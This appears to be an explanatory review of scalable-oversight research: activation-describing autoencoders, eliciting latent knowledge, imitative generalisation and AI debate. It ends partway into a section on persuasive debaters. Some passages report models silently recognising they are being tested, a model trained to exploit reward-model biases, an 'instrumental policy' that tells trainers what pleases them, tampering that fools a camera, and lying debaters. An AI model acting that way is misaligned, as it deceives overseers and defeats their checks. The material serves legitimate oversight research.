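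The same article describes an experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one run, Claude gave its best guesses for the head start, as usual. In another, the experimenters told it to make every statement false. They then trained both autoencoders in the same way and had Claude judge whether the claims fitted the text.

| Descriptions used for the head start | Final FVE | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after it |
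|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

Descriptions that were 99.3% implausible allowed almost as good a reconstruction as the ordinary ones, partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each description, which deals with that word, still reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in a regular way that the reconstruction model could learn. Main training did remove material that didn't help reconstruction. When Claude ended every description with a demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of training.

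Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this problem is built into the criterion. A successful reconstruction shows that a description is specific enough to pick out the activation, but not that the description is true, just as a file number can identify a contract perfectly without describing its terms. The false-description experiment supports their argument, at least for a small model with limited training data. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 provides further support, since it wrote more plausible claims than the small one despite a lower FVE of 0.61.

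An overseer can check claims about the text by reading it, but claims about the model's own processing are more interesting and much harder to check. On 10 of 16 tests of Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested in more than 5% of transcripts that the model recognised it was being tested, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions became less common, or at least no more common, when they made the tests more realistic, and more common when they altered the activations to strengthen the model's representation of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. The experiments show that the descriptions vary with something related to testing, but they don't settle whether it amounts to a belief.

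The descriptions have nevertheless led to findings that people could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. They recommend reading descriptions for themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several positions in a text. Removing a true claim tends to damage the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference is too unreliable to settle individual cases.

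Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded truth directly by having a language model judge claims during the last 50 rounds of training. The judge rewarded claims it could verify and penalised false ones. The claims became considerably more accurate, with little harm to most other measures. When the judge's reward applied throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, presumably because a vague claim is harder to prove false.

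Every measure of usefulness rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written or what method a model had used on a mathematics problem. An overseer who stopped training when the reconstruction score was highest could therefore end up with less informative descriptions than it had earlier.

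### Editing the words

If a description captures what an activation does, changing the description should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written the rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, and rebuilt an activation from the edited text.

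This is almost exactly Christiano's recipe for teaching an operation on codes: decode z, edit the result, and encode it again to get E(F(D(z))). Putting the rebuilt activation in place of the original had no effect on the rhyme. The researchers had more success when they also rebuilt an activation from the unedited description and used only the difference between the two,

Δ = E(F(D(z))) − E(D(z)).

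They scaled Δ to a chosen strength and added it to the original activation. At high enough strength, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the change worked cleanly only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Using the difference preserves whatever the description omitted, whereas replacing the activation discards it. That may be why only the first method worked, though the researchers also suspect that the plan for the rhyme was spread over several positions or was more active at another layer. Replacement did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes. Overseers can learn from this that even a good description may be a poor substitute for the code itself.

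The mouse experiment might have worked simply because adding anything about mice to a model's activations makes it write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the model's activations. The model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind, although the edit mentioned no particular answer.

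Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. Both readings imply that the edited words had roughly the intended effect, which is what an overseer who wants to change a code needs. But small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

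### What a model can put into words

Some activations may have no good description. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the part of a model's internal state that the model could report (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026). Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, measures how activations affect the words a model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. The lens finds the concepts that a model is "poised to verbalize" (*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). The researchers call the resulting set of representations the *J-space*.

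Anthropic reports that patterns in the J-space carry the steps of Claude's silent reasoning, though they are smaller in magnitude than other representations. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. But the J-space plays no part in most of what Claude does, including fluent speech, correct grammar and simple recall. When the researchers blocked it, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities.

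This is encouraging for an overseer who mainly wants to follow deliberate reasoning, which seems to be the part most open to description. It also shows a weakness of the reconstruction score, FVE, which weights every kind of variation by its size. An autoencoder could rebuild most of an activation and still miss a small pattern that decides the answer. And if an operation on the archive's codes works automatically, as grammar does, the model may be unable to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a similar worry about hidden triggers, which a model may respond to without being able to name.

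What an overseer finds also depends on which layer they read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers, whereas each Claude autoencoder reads a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been deliberately trained to exploit the biases of the *reward model*, which scores a model's answers during training. Descriptions from just before the middle layer mentioned this aim, while those from two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not the aim that connected them.

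Descriptions of activations can omit even what a model states openly in its writing. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of activations right beside those words didn't mention the suspicion. An overseer therefore can't treat the absence of something from a description as evidence that the code doesn't contain it.

Bazzani and Mossing gave the describing model activations from 28 layers so that it depended less on any one layer. This helped it find some secret words that were clearer in early layers. Neither this nor their other changes made it better at telling whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the original model would have done without the hint, in which case no describing model could recover it.

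Describing every activation would also produce too much text to read. A description of a single activation can be about 500 tokens long, so describing one layer's activations for the million-word archive could produce 500 million words, 500 times its length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to cover more than about 10,000 tokens of a transcript. Some of the training can be reused, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an autoencoder still works well on lightly retrained versions of its target model.

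Bazzani and Mossing cut the number of descriptions by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made it easier to detect that a model was inventing facts, as long as the stretch was no longer than the invented passage. But it made secret words harder to find, because they showed up mostly at one position and the other positions weakened that signal in the average. An overseer who averaged over whole contracts would probably still learn what each was about, but could miss a right to cancel that appears in one clause.

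## Checking a body of learned knowledge too large to read

An overseer can learn something about how a model handled one passage from a description of one activation, but little about what the model learned from all its training data. Suppose the company buys a model that was trained on the histories of two million supplier relationships and accurately predicts which suppliers will cancel. Its knowledge of suppliers is spread over billions of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The overseer can't read the histories or the weights, so she can't easily tell whether the model's answers reflect what it has learned.

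### Facts that nobody can check

An overseer can check the prediction "this supplier will cancel within a year" by waiting a year. She has no such check for "this supplier is losing patience with the company", even though a model might need to estimate the supplier's patience to predict cancellations well. Christiano (2020), in *Inaccessible Information*, calls facts like the supplier's patience *inaccessible*. Information is accessible if someone can check it at least once during training, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also supplies it. For example, a model trained to predict the next day might also predict the next month correctly, though Christiano calls relying on this "kind of dicey". By the same standard, a person's bank statement is accessible, but how much money they really have may not be. It is also easier to find out whether an argument is convincing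 than whether it is correct.

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* imagines a society that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. That society could train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions to forecast them accurately many days ahead. People would not learn the law of gravitation from those forecasts, even if the network relied on something equivalent to it.

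To fix this, the trainer could also train the model to answer questions about the supplier's patience, but could reward only answers that sound plausible and agree with one another, because nobody has the correct ones. Christiano points out that two different models would earn this reward. One puts its actual estimate of the supplier into words. The other follows what he calls the *instrumental policy* and gives whatever answer will most please the trainer. The instrumental policy may be easier to learn, because a model that predicts checkable facts can already predict the trainer's reaction, whereas putting its estimates into words takes extra machinery. The instrumental policy also scores better if the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the trainer.

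Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made this a research problem. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each possible plan. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake can look as good on camera as one that protects it. They add a *reporter*, which answers questions using the system's internal computations, and train it on cases so simple that people are sure what happened. In harder cases, the reporter's answers might reveal the tampering, or they might match what a person watching the video would believe. Both ways of answering fit the training cases equally well, so they reject this strategy because they want a method that works even in the worst case.

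The problem matters most when someone else's AI can use the missing facts. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured quantities. It would run down whatever it didn't measure, such as customers' goodwill and the quality of its code. He fears that people who can ask their AI systems only about accessible facts will similarly lose out to systems that plan with everything they have learned.

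### Claims whose only support is a track record

Dividing questions among many people doesn't solve this problem by itself. On AXRP in 2021, Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the example of two models debating how to solve a physics problem. One claims that conservation of energy leads to the right answer more often than adding up forces, and its only reason is that this has worked on many problems. The other claims the opposite, for the same kind of reason.

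In principle, the first model could claim that its method worked on both halves of the training data and let its opponent challenge either half. Repeating this 21 times would narrow two million examples to one. Barnes considers this impractical because the models would have to go back to the data whenever such a claim came up. She would rather go through the data once and record what it teaches in an object that people and models could consult in any number of debates.

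### Searching for the right background material

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) describes how to find such an object. If the set of past cases, D, is small, the company can hire someone to read all of it and then predict the outcomes in the new cases, D\*. If D\* is large, she can predict the outcomes for a random sample of it, and a model can learn to imitate her on the rest. She, rather than the model, then works out which lessons from the past cases apply to the new ones.

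When D is too large to read, she instead receives *z*, a few pages of background material that might contain rules of thumb, assumptions and numerical estimates. People contribute two kinds of judgement. They rate how plausible z is before anyone consults the data, written Prior(z), and they estimate how likely each outcome y is for a case x if z is true, written P(y | x, z). Models learn to imitate both judgements so that the search doesn't need a person at every step. The search looks for the z that maximises

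log Prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum covers every case in D.

This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, which turns a product into a sum. If the cases are independent given z, the probability of z after seeing all of D is proportional to Prior(z) times the product of P(y | x, z) over all cases. The z with the highest score is therefore the background material that a person would find most probable if she could read all of D and update her beliefs perfectly. Nobody has to consider more than one case at a time to find it. People then use this z to predict a sample of D\*, and a final model learns to imitate their predictions.

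Christiano wants z to allow for uncertainty rather than be a single rigid theory. For example, z can include the claim that between 40% and 60% of suppliers who receive three late payments will cancel. Prior(z) then measures how far this whole set of beliefs departs from what people believed at the start.

Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). She calls the method *imitative generalisation* because the step from old cases to new ones imitates human reasoning. Ordinary training also has a prior, meaning it favours some rules over others that fit the data equally well, but nobody chose that prior and people have little reason to trust it. On AXRP, Barnes said she worried that training might favour a model that reasons about how to get a high score. If the data contain mistakes, such a model fits the data better than an honest one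 because it reproduces the mistakes.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes's main example is a collection of dog photographs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The new photographs include huskies on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but not the breeds, and z is a written guide to telling the breeds apart. One guide describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another says a picture shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white.

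Suppose there are 100 old photographs, and labellers using either guide give the correct breed a probability of 0.9 each time. Suppose also that people think the wolf guide has a one-in-100 chance of being right and the snow guide a one-in-100,000 chance. The scores below use these invented figures and base-10 logarithms.

| Guide | log Prior(z) | Fit to 100 photographs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
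| "Looks like a wolf" | −2 | −4.58 | −6.58 |
| "Lower half is white" | −5 | −4.58 | −9.58 |

Both guides fit the data equally well, but the prior favours the wolf guide by a factor of 1,000. Labellers with the wolf guide recognise a husky on grass, while those with the snow guide would probably choose another breed.

A small but steady advantage in fit can outweigh a sensible prior, because the prior counts once and the data count once per photograph. Suppose the snow guide lets labellers give the correct breed a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.9, because snow is easier to spot than a resemblance to a wolf. After 100 photographs the wolf guide is still ahead, at −6.58 against −7.23. The snow guide overtakes it at the 128th photograph, and after 200 it leads at −9.46 against −11.15.

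A third guide could avoid the problem by saying that huskies look like wolves and that all the huskies in the old collection were standing on snow. If it fits as well as the snow guide and people give it a 1-in-1,000 chance of being right, it scores −7.46 after 200 photographs, which is better than the other two guides. Labellers would also know not to rely on the remark about snow when labelling a different collection. But the search has to find this guide, and a person has to have some idea that the two collections differ.

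### When the background material outgrows its reader

Christiano concedes that a person who reads a few pages would predict less well than one who had spent years practising on D, and probably less well than a network trained on D directly. To be competitive, z may have to be as large as a library. Amplification or debate would then produce both judgements, Prior(z) and P(y | x, z). Assuming everything in the library is true, two models could argue about what to predict for one supplier, and the overseer would read almost nothing except the few lines each model quotes to support its case.

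The library may be too large to write down. Christiano considers a text of trillions of words, and a person reading 200 words a minute would take about 9,500 years to read one trillion. He suggests a model, M_z, that produces any requested part of the text. In the simplest version, M_z receives a number i and returns the i-th word. He doubts that such a flat text would work and prefers a tree, like the one in his approval-maximizing representations, in which M_z only has to unpack one item at a time into slightly simpler ones. If every item unpacks into ten and the lowest ones are 100-word passages, a debater could reach any passage in a trillion-word library in ten steps from the top.

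The search also has to become more indirect, because the model that estimates P(y | x, z) can't take all of M_z as input. Christiano proposes giving each possible library a compact code and searching among the codes. M_z would take a code and a request, and would learn through iterated amplification to produce the kind of material that a well-assisted person might propose. The search would select a code that nobody can read, and the library would exist only in the parts that people asked M_z to produce.

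A passage that nobody requested during the search could therefore first appear when someone applies z to a new case, and nobody would have tested it. In a discussion below his article, Christiano replied that the debate about Prior(z) should prevent this. Unnecessary material makes z less plausible, so a model arguing against z has a reason to request any passage that doesn't help explain the old cases. His reply assumes that this model can find the passage, which would be hard in a library of ten billion passages.

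### One probability for a thousand claims

People may be unable to judge the prior of anything so large. If z makes 1,000 independent claims and a person is 99% sure of each, the chance that all are true is about one in 23,000. Real claims depend on one another, and some conflicts don't show up when claims are checked in small groups. For example, z might include the claims that supplier A is cheaper than B, B is cheaper than C, and C is cheaper than A. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. A thousand claims contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, so an overseer who looks at a few claims at a time could easily miss a contradiction.

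Barnes would avoid asking for absolute probabilities. People can compare two versions of z, and a model can learn from their preferences. This makes the task much easier when the versions differ in a single claim. If r stands for everything they share, and s and s′ for the claim that differs, then

Prior(r and s′) / Prior(r and s) = P(s′ | r) / P(s | r).

The tiny probability of r cancels out, and the person only has to judge which claim fits better with the rest. She still needs help finding the parts of r that matter. In the three-supplier example, someone has to show her the other two price comparisons.

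A critic also objected that people judge even simple claims badly in advance, which is why they need science. Barnes answered that science helps mostly by collecting data, and that scientists still need a prior to prefer simple theories among the infinitely many that fit the data. If assisted people came to think a neural network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it. Barnes said she didn't know how serious the objection about large sets of claims was. Comparing versions seems a good answer for small changes, but it helps little in choosing between two libraries that describe the world in very different terms.

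### Text or an annotated network

Text also makes the search harder. Ordinary training calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score, then moves all the weights in the direction that improves it, which can't be done with the words of a sentence. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people propose new versions of z and training a model to imitate how they explore. Christiano hopes that such a model would be fairly easy to learn and that searching through its codes would be no harder than searching through neural networks. He finds both plausible, but also lists the search among the main problems with the proposal.

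Some knowledge may also be poorly suited to text. Barnes said on AXRP that writing down everything in AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, would be "horribly inefficient" and that people would have no idea what the text meant. Photographs of dogs are an easier case, because people are good at seeing and can add diagrams to a written guide.

Her alternative is for z to be a neural network with written notes on what its parts do. One note might say that neuron 327 responds to dog ears, and another that the last neuron indicates a husky. The search would adjust the weights and the notes together, and it could begin with a network already trained on D. Barnes illustrates the advantage with a blind person who has to label photographs. With only a text, they would have to find edges and shapes by doing calculations on individual pixels. An annotated network could detect ears,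 tails and fluffy coats for them, and they could reason from there. The notes don't have to explain how such detectors work, so they can be much shorter than a complete text.

The notes could still be wrong. If a note described a boat detector as a detector for pointed ears, people who relied on it would label dogs badly and z would get a low score. But someone could ignore most of the notes and copy the network's final answer, and false notes would then not reduce the fit. For example, a network might recognise huskies by the snow, with its snow detector labelled "husky detector", and still do well on the old photographs. Barnes relies on the prior to catch this. A person who saw that the "husky detector" received a signal from white backgrounds and none from ears or fur would rate the arrangement as implausible.

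That seems a reasonable check when people already know roughly what the network should be doing. It would be much weaker for protein folding, where people have no similar idea of what a sensible arrangement looks like. Barnes doesn't know what kind of notes would let a person understand a network well enough to use everything in it.

The annotated network closely resembles *Microscope AI*, a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a network, study what it had learned, and use that knowledge themselves without running the network on real tasks. They wouldn't have to deploy anything resembling an agent, and they could inspect each idea before using it. Microscope AI extracts the readable object after training, while imitative generalisation searches for one from the start. Both depend on such an object existing for a given network.

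### A z as large as the network

One possible z consists of a single instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. It fits the old cases as well as the network does, but the overseer still can't check the answers. On AXRP, Barnes said that the human prior would have to penalize this z enough that any version revealing more of the network's structure would score better. She thought this "seems sort of doable" but found it very confusing.

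The husky example shows how strong the penalty might have to be. Suppose a readable z gives the correct outcome a probability of 0.95 in each of a million cases, and the network gives it 0.96. The network then fits better by a factor of about 10⁴⁵⁴⁸. No reasonable person would call a claim that improbable just because it was hard to understand. The developer could forbid black boxes, but would have to accept lower accuracy. Avoiding this tradeoff requires a readable z that fits as well as the network.

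Christiano came to a similar view of z's size. When he wrote *Learning the prior*, he imagined a z much bigger than the network, with M_z producing parts of it on request. He later told a reader that he had generally moved away from this idea, partly because of obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither side can find with reasonable effort. He now expected z to be about the same size as the network's weights and to reflect their structure, because the weights already condense what training extracted from D and z only has to compete with them.

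This removes the trillion-word library, but it makes z much more like the network, which nobody could read in the first place. Christiano admitted that finding such a z "seems really hard" and might only restate the original problem. He considered a person with plenty of time to study a z as large as the network, and expected the extension to people with less time to be straightforward. The difference in time is large, since looking once through a network with eight billion weights, at one weight per second, would take about 250 years.

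### Rare failures and the lack of experiments

Even a perfect z wouldn't guarantee that the final model, which imitates people's predictions, behaves well every time. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked Christiano about a model that learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions, with a 1/(10N) chance of giving a catastrophic answer each time. For large N, the model has about a 90% chance of giving no such answer during training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method only secures good answers on average and that developers need something else to guard against failures too rare to appear in training. He argued that the method still helps, because without something like z people wouldn't know which answers were good. He also expected the final model to be as easy to fool with subtly altered pictures as existing image classifiers.

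Nobody appears to have run a substantial experiment with the complete method. Barnes called it "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and she told AXRP that none of the versions she and her colleagues had in mind seemed likely to work as it stood. She expected any practical version to need changes, and she didn't know whether one of those changes would break the scheme.

The closest thing to evidence is an anecdote about OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several vision networks respond to. According to Barnes, the team that built it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by playing with it. People can evidently learn something useful from looking inside a network when it works in a domain they perceive well. Nobody measured how much of the network's knowledge the team had recovered, or whether they could label new photographs as accurately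 as the network did.

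## Letting two models argue over an object the judge has not seen

An overseer can't search a million-word archive, but two models that have searched it can tell her where to look. In a debate, the models will agree about most of the archive, and she can ignore those points. She reads only the few passages their dispute depends on.

### Halving a disagreement

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, have read a list of 1,048,576 numbers that the judge has not seen. Alice gives a total for the list, and Bob says it is wrong. Alice must then state the sums of the first and second halves, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two sums must be wrong too. Bob picks the half whose sum he disputes, Alice splits it the same way, and Bob chooses again.

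The disputed range halves each round, so 20 rounds reduce it from 1,048,576 numbers to one. By then Alice has committed to a value for that number. The judge looks up the number, and Alice wins if it matches her value. The judge has done 20 additions and read one number, whereas reading the whole list at one number per second would take 12 days. A list twice as long would need only one more round.

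If Alice's total is right, she can win by giving correct sums throughout, whichever halves Bob disputes. If it is wrong, Bob can always choose a half with a wrong sum, provided he knows the correct sums. If he guessed, and only one of the two halves was wrong each time, he would reach the error about once in a million debates. The method therefore saves the judge work, but the debaters still have to compute the sums.

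Irving and colleagues use this kind of bisection to count the prime numbers below some limit, and to check a long simulation by asking for its state at the halfway point. They also use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to show how far debate could extend a judge's reach. Let H(q, x, y) be 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q after she says x and Bob replies y. Alice can win a debate of one statement each if

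∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that she has some statement to which Bob has no good reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. A judge with a fast algorithm can solve the problems in the class P by herself, and she can check proposed solutions to those in NP. With enough turns, debate reaches PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves. The proof assumes debaters who play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, since they don't expect trainable models to solve everything in PSPACE.

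### Showing a conflict, or failing to find one

In the contract archive, bisection suits questions about quantities. If Alice counts how many of the 20,000 clauses set a late-payment fee, 15 rounds are enough to narrow a dispute about her count to one clause.

A claimed conflict is even simpler to debate. Alice points to the clause that requires the company to store goods in Leeds and to the insurance exclusion. Bob might answer by pointing to an amendment that restores cover for the warehouse, and Alice might then point to the date the amendment expired. The judge reads a few short passages, one or two at a time, and never has to search for them.

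If Alice claims instead that the archive contains no conflicts, she cannot prove it by pointing to any clause. Bob can refute her with a single pair of conflicting clauses, so the evidence for her claim is that he looked for such a pair and failed to find one. The strength of that evidence depends on how good he is at looking. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the archive contains a conflict. If Bob would find an existing conflict 90% of the time, his failure lowers this to 9%. If he would find it only half the time, the chance is still 33%. The judge should also consider whether Bob shares Alice's blind spots. If both are copies of one model, they may overlook the same clause.

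### Recognising a digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues tried debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. It was right 59.4% of the time, and a second judge, trained on four pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. In the debates, both players saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, which then chose whichever of the two digits it rated more likely.

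| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar may change digit | Debate, liar must commit to a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to a digit helps so much because the honest player can then choose pixels that are evidence against that digit. Otherwise, a few pixels have to rule out all nine wrong answers at once. The researchers tried all nine lies and counted the liar as the winner if any of them worked, so poor choices of lie don't inflate the last column.

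The experiment was heavily simplified. It involved no language and no people, and the players couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed. Instead of trained debaters, a search program chose each move by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game, and it could consult the judge without limit. The players could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest player couldn't point to the black area that distinguishes a 4 from a 9. Most of the successful lies involved an 8 or a 9. The experiment also didn't compare debate with a single helpful player choosing all the pixels, so the results show that debate beats random evidence but not that an opponent is necessary to do so.

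### Stories the judge has not read

Later experiments with human judges mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. The researchers kept the correct answer and one tempting wrong answer for each question, so a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

The first experiments showed no benefit from debate. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for each answer and support it with short extracts. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story. The extracts made them more accurate, but the arguments brought no further improvement. The same group then added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*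 (2022) reports that judges who saw only the story and extracts were correct 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.2% for those who also read both rounds of arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, did not let the judge read the story at all. Most of their debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software had checked against the story. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop. The researchers compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

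Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds instead of 4 and revealed only 3.5% of the story. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. GPT-4 often repeated quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges could easily tell when a GPT-4 consultant was defending one.

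*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports Michael and colleagues' explanation for why these judges benefited when the earlier ones hadn't: their debates could run longer, their judges couldn't read the story at all, and the judges could ask questions. The ability to ask questions probably matters least, given the result of the next experiment.

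Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got clearly positive results with models as debaters. Each debater wrote up to 150 words per round for three rounds. For the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo drafted every argument 16 times, and another model picked the draft most likely to persuade the judge.

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
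|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model with the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed roughly 60% of the gap between answering with no information about the story and answering with its full text. People did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters. Their confidence was also a fair guide to their accuracy. When they could not question the debaters, discarding every judgement made with less than 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions about the stories and raised accuracy to 94%. An overseer could accept such confident judgements and send the others for further work.

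When people judged a debate wrongly, it was most often because the honest debater had made a weak case, usually with badly chosen quotations. Michael and colleagues found much the same with human debaters, where the honest side had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the wrongly judged debates. Better debaters should make fewer such mistakes, but they should also be better at lying. The models in these experiments are now several generations old.

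### Why quotations have to be verified

Debate depends on some evidence that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues give the example of two players who can argue indefinitely about whether a coin that nobody ever reveals shows heads or tails. Similarly, if debaters could make up passages from a text the judge hadn't read, the liar could invent a whole story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

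In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, a program marked a quotation as verified only if it exactly matched the story. A model judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they had to argue without quotations. This fits the first result of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges gained from the extracts but not from the arguments. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because people find debates with arguments more natural to read. But an overseer who cares mainly about accuracy might do better to give debaters less room for their own words and more for quotations.

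For the archive, a hash tree could confirm that a quotation matches the stored text, but not that it is representative. A debater might accurately quote "the tenant may leave after two years" from a sentence that begins "If the landlord agrees in writing". An opponent who has read the lease can point out the missing words, and the judge can use the hash tree to check that they are in the text.

A genuine quotation can mislead a judge, as one question used by Parrish and colleagues shows. In the story, an alien ship has carried off some passengers, and the judge must decide whether it plans to deliver them to its masters or to bounty hunters. The writer arguing for bounty hunters, the wrong answer, quoted the ship saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and suggested that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The other writer replied that the story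 never mentions bounty hunters. The judge could not confirm this from extracts and had to rely on the opponent's failure to produce one that refuted it.

Debaters can't quote a source for everything they know. Khan and colleagues expect debates about mathematics to need simulators and debates about physics to need experimental data. They also warn that stronger models may know things from training that they can't easily cite or prove. A model's estimate of a supplier's patience may be an example.

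### When no text is hidden

A judge who can't read the story has to obtain the relevant facts and reason about them correctly. Hidden-text experiments measure both together, so a debate that only brought her the right passage would still raise her score. To measure how much debate helps her reason, researchers have to let her see everything the debaters see.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared both situations on nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and various weaker models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat answering without help, except with the weakest judge, but giving the judge the article worked better than any debate. On tasks with nothing to hide, such as mathematics and logic, debate was hardly better than letting the judge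 answer alone. With debate on these tasks, GPT-3.5 improved slightly as a judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, and the weakest judge did worse.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps such a judge, using newer models. Judges received a programming problem or a visual puzzle together with a stronger model's answer. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the answer. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five debater-judge pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and made no difference in the other two. The largest improvement came with Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge.

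The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge then checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input. In the two pairings where the critic didn't help, the judge treated its objection as an opinion to summarise and checked less than it had without a critic. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule, but the two conditions make sense, and a developer can test for them before relying on debate.

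Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who had no expertise and no source text to consult. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of judges who had a single consultant instead of a debate fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

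The paper describes this as support for debate with human judges, but the support is modest. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, and the debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The debate group's final score is slightly above the 50% that guessing would give and far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reached with verified quotations. With models as judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

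Finding the two clauses about Leeds in the archive is a hidden-text problem, and debate has done well on those. The judge must then decide whether the clauses really conflict. She can expect less help from debate with that decision unless the debaters understand contracts better than she does and she checks their reasoning.

### When one debater is more persuasive

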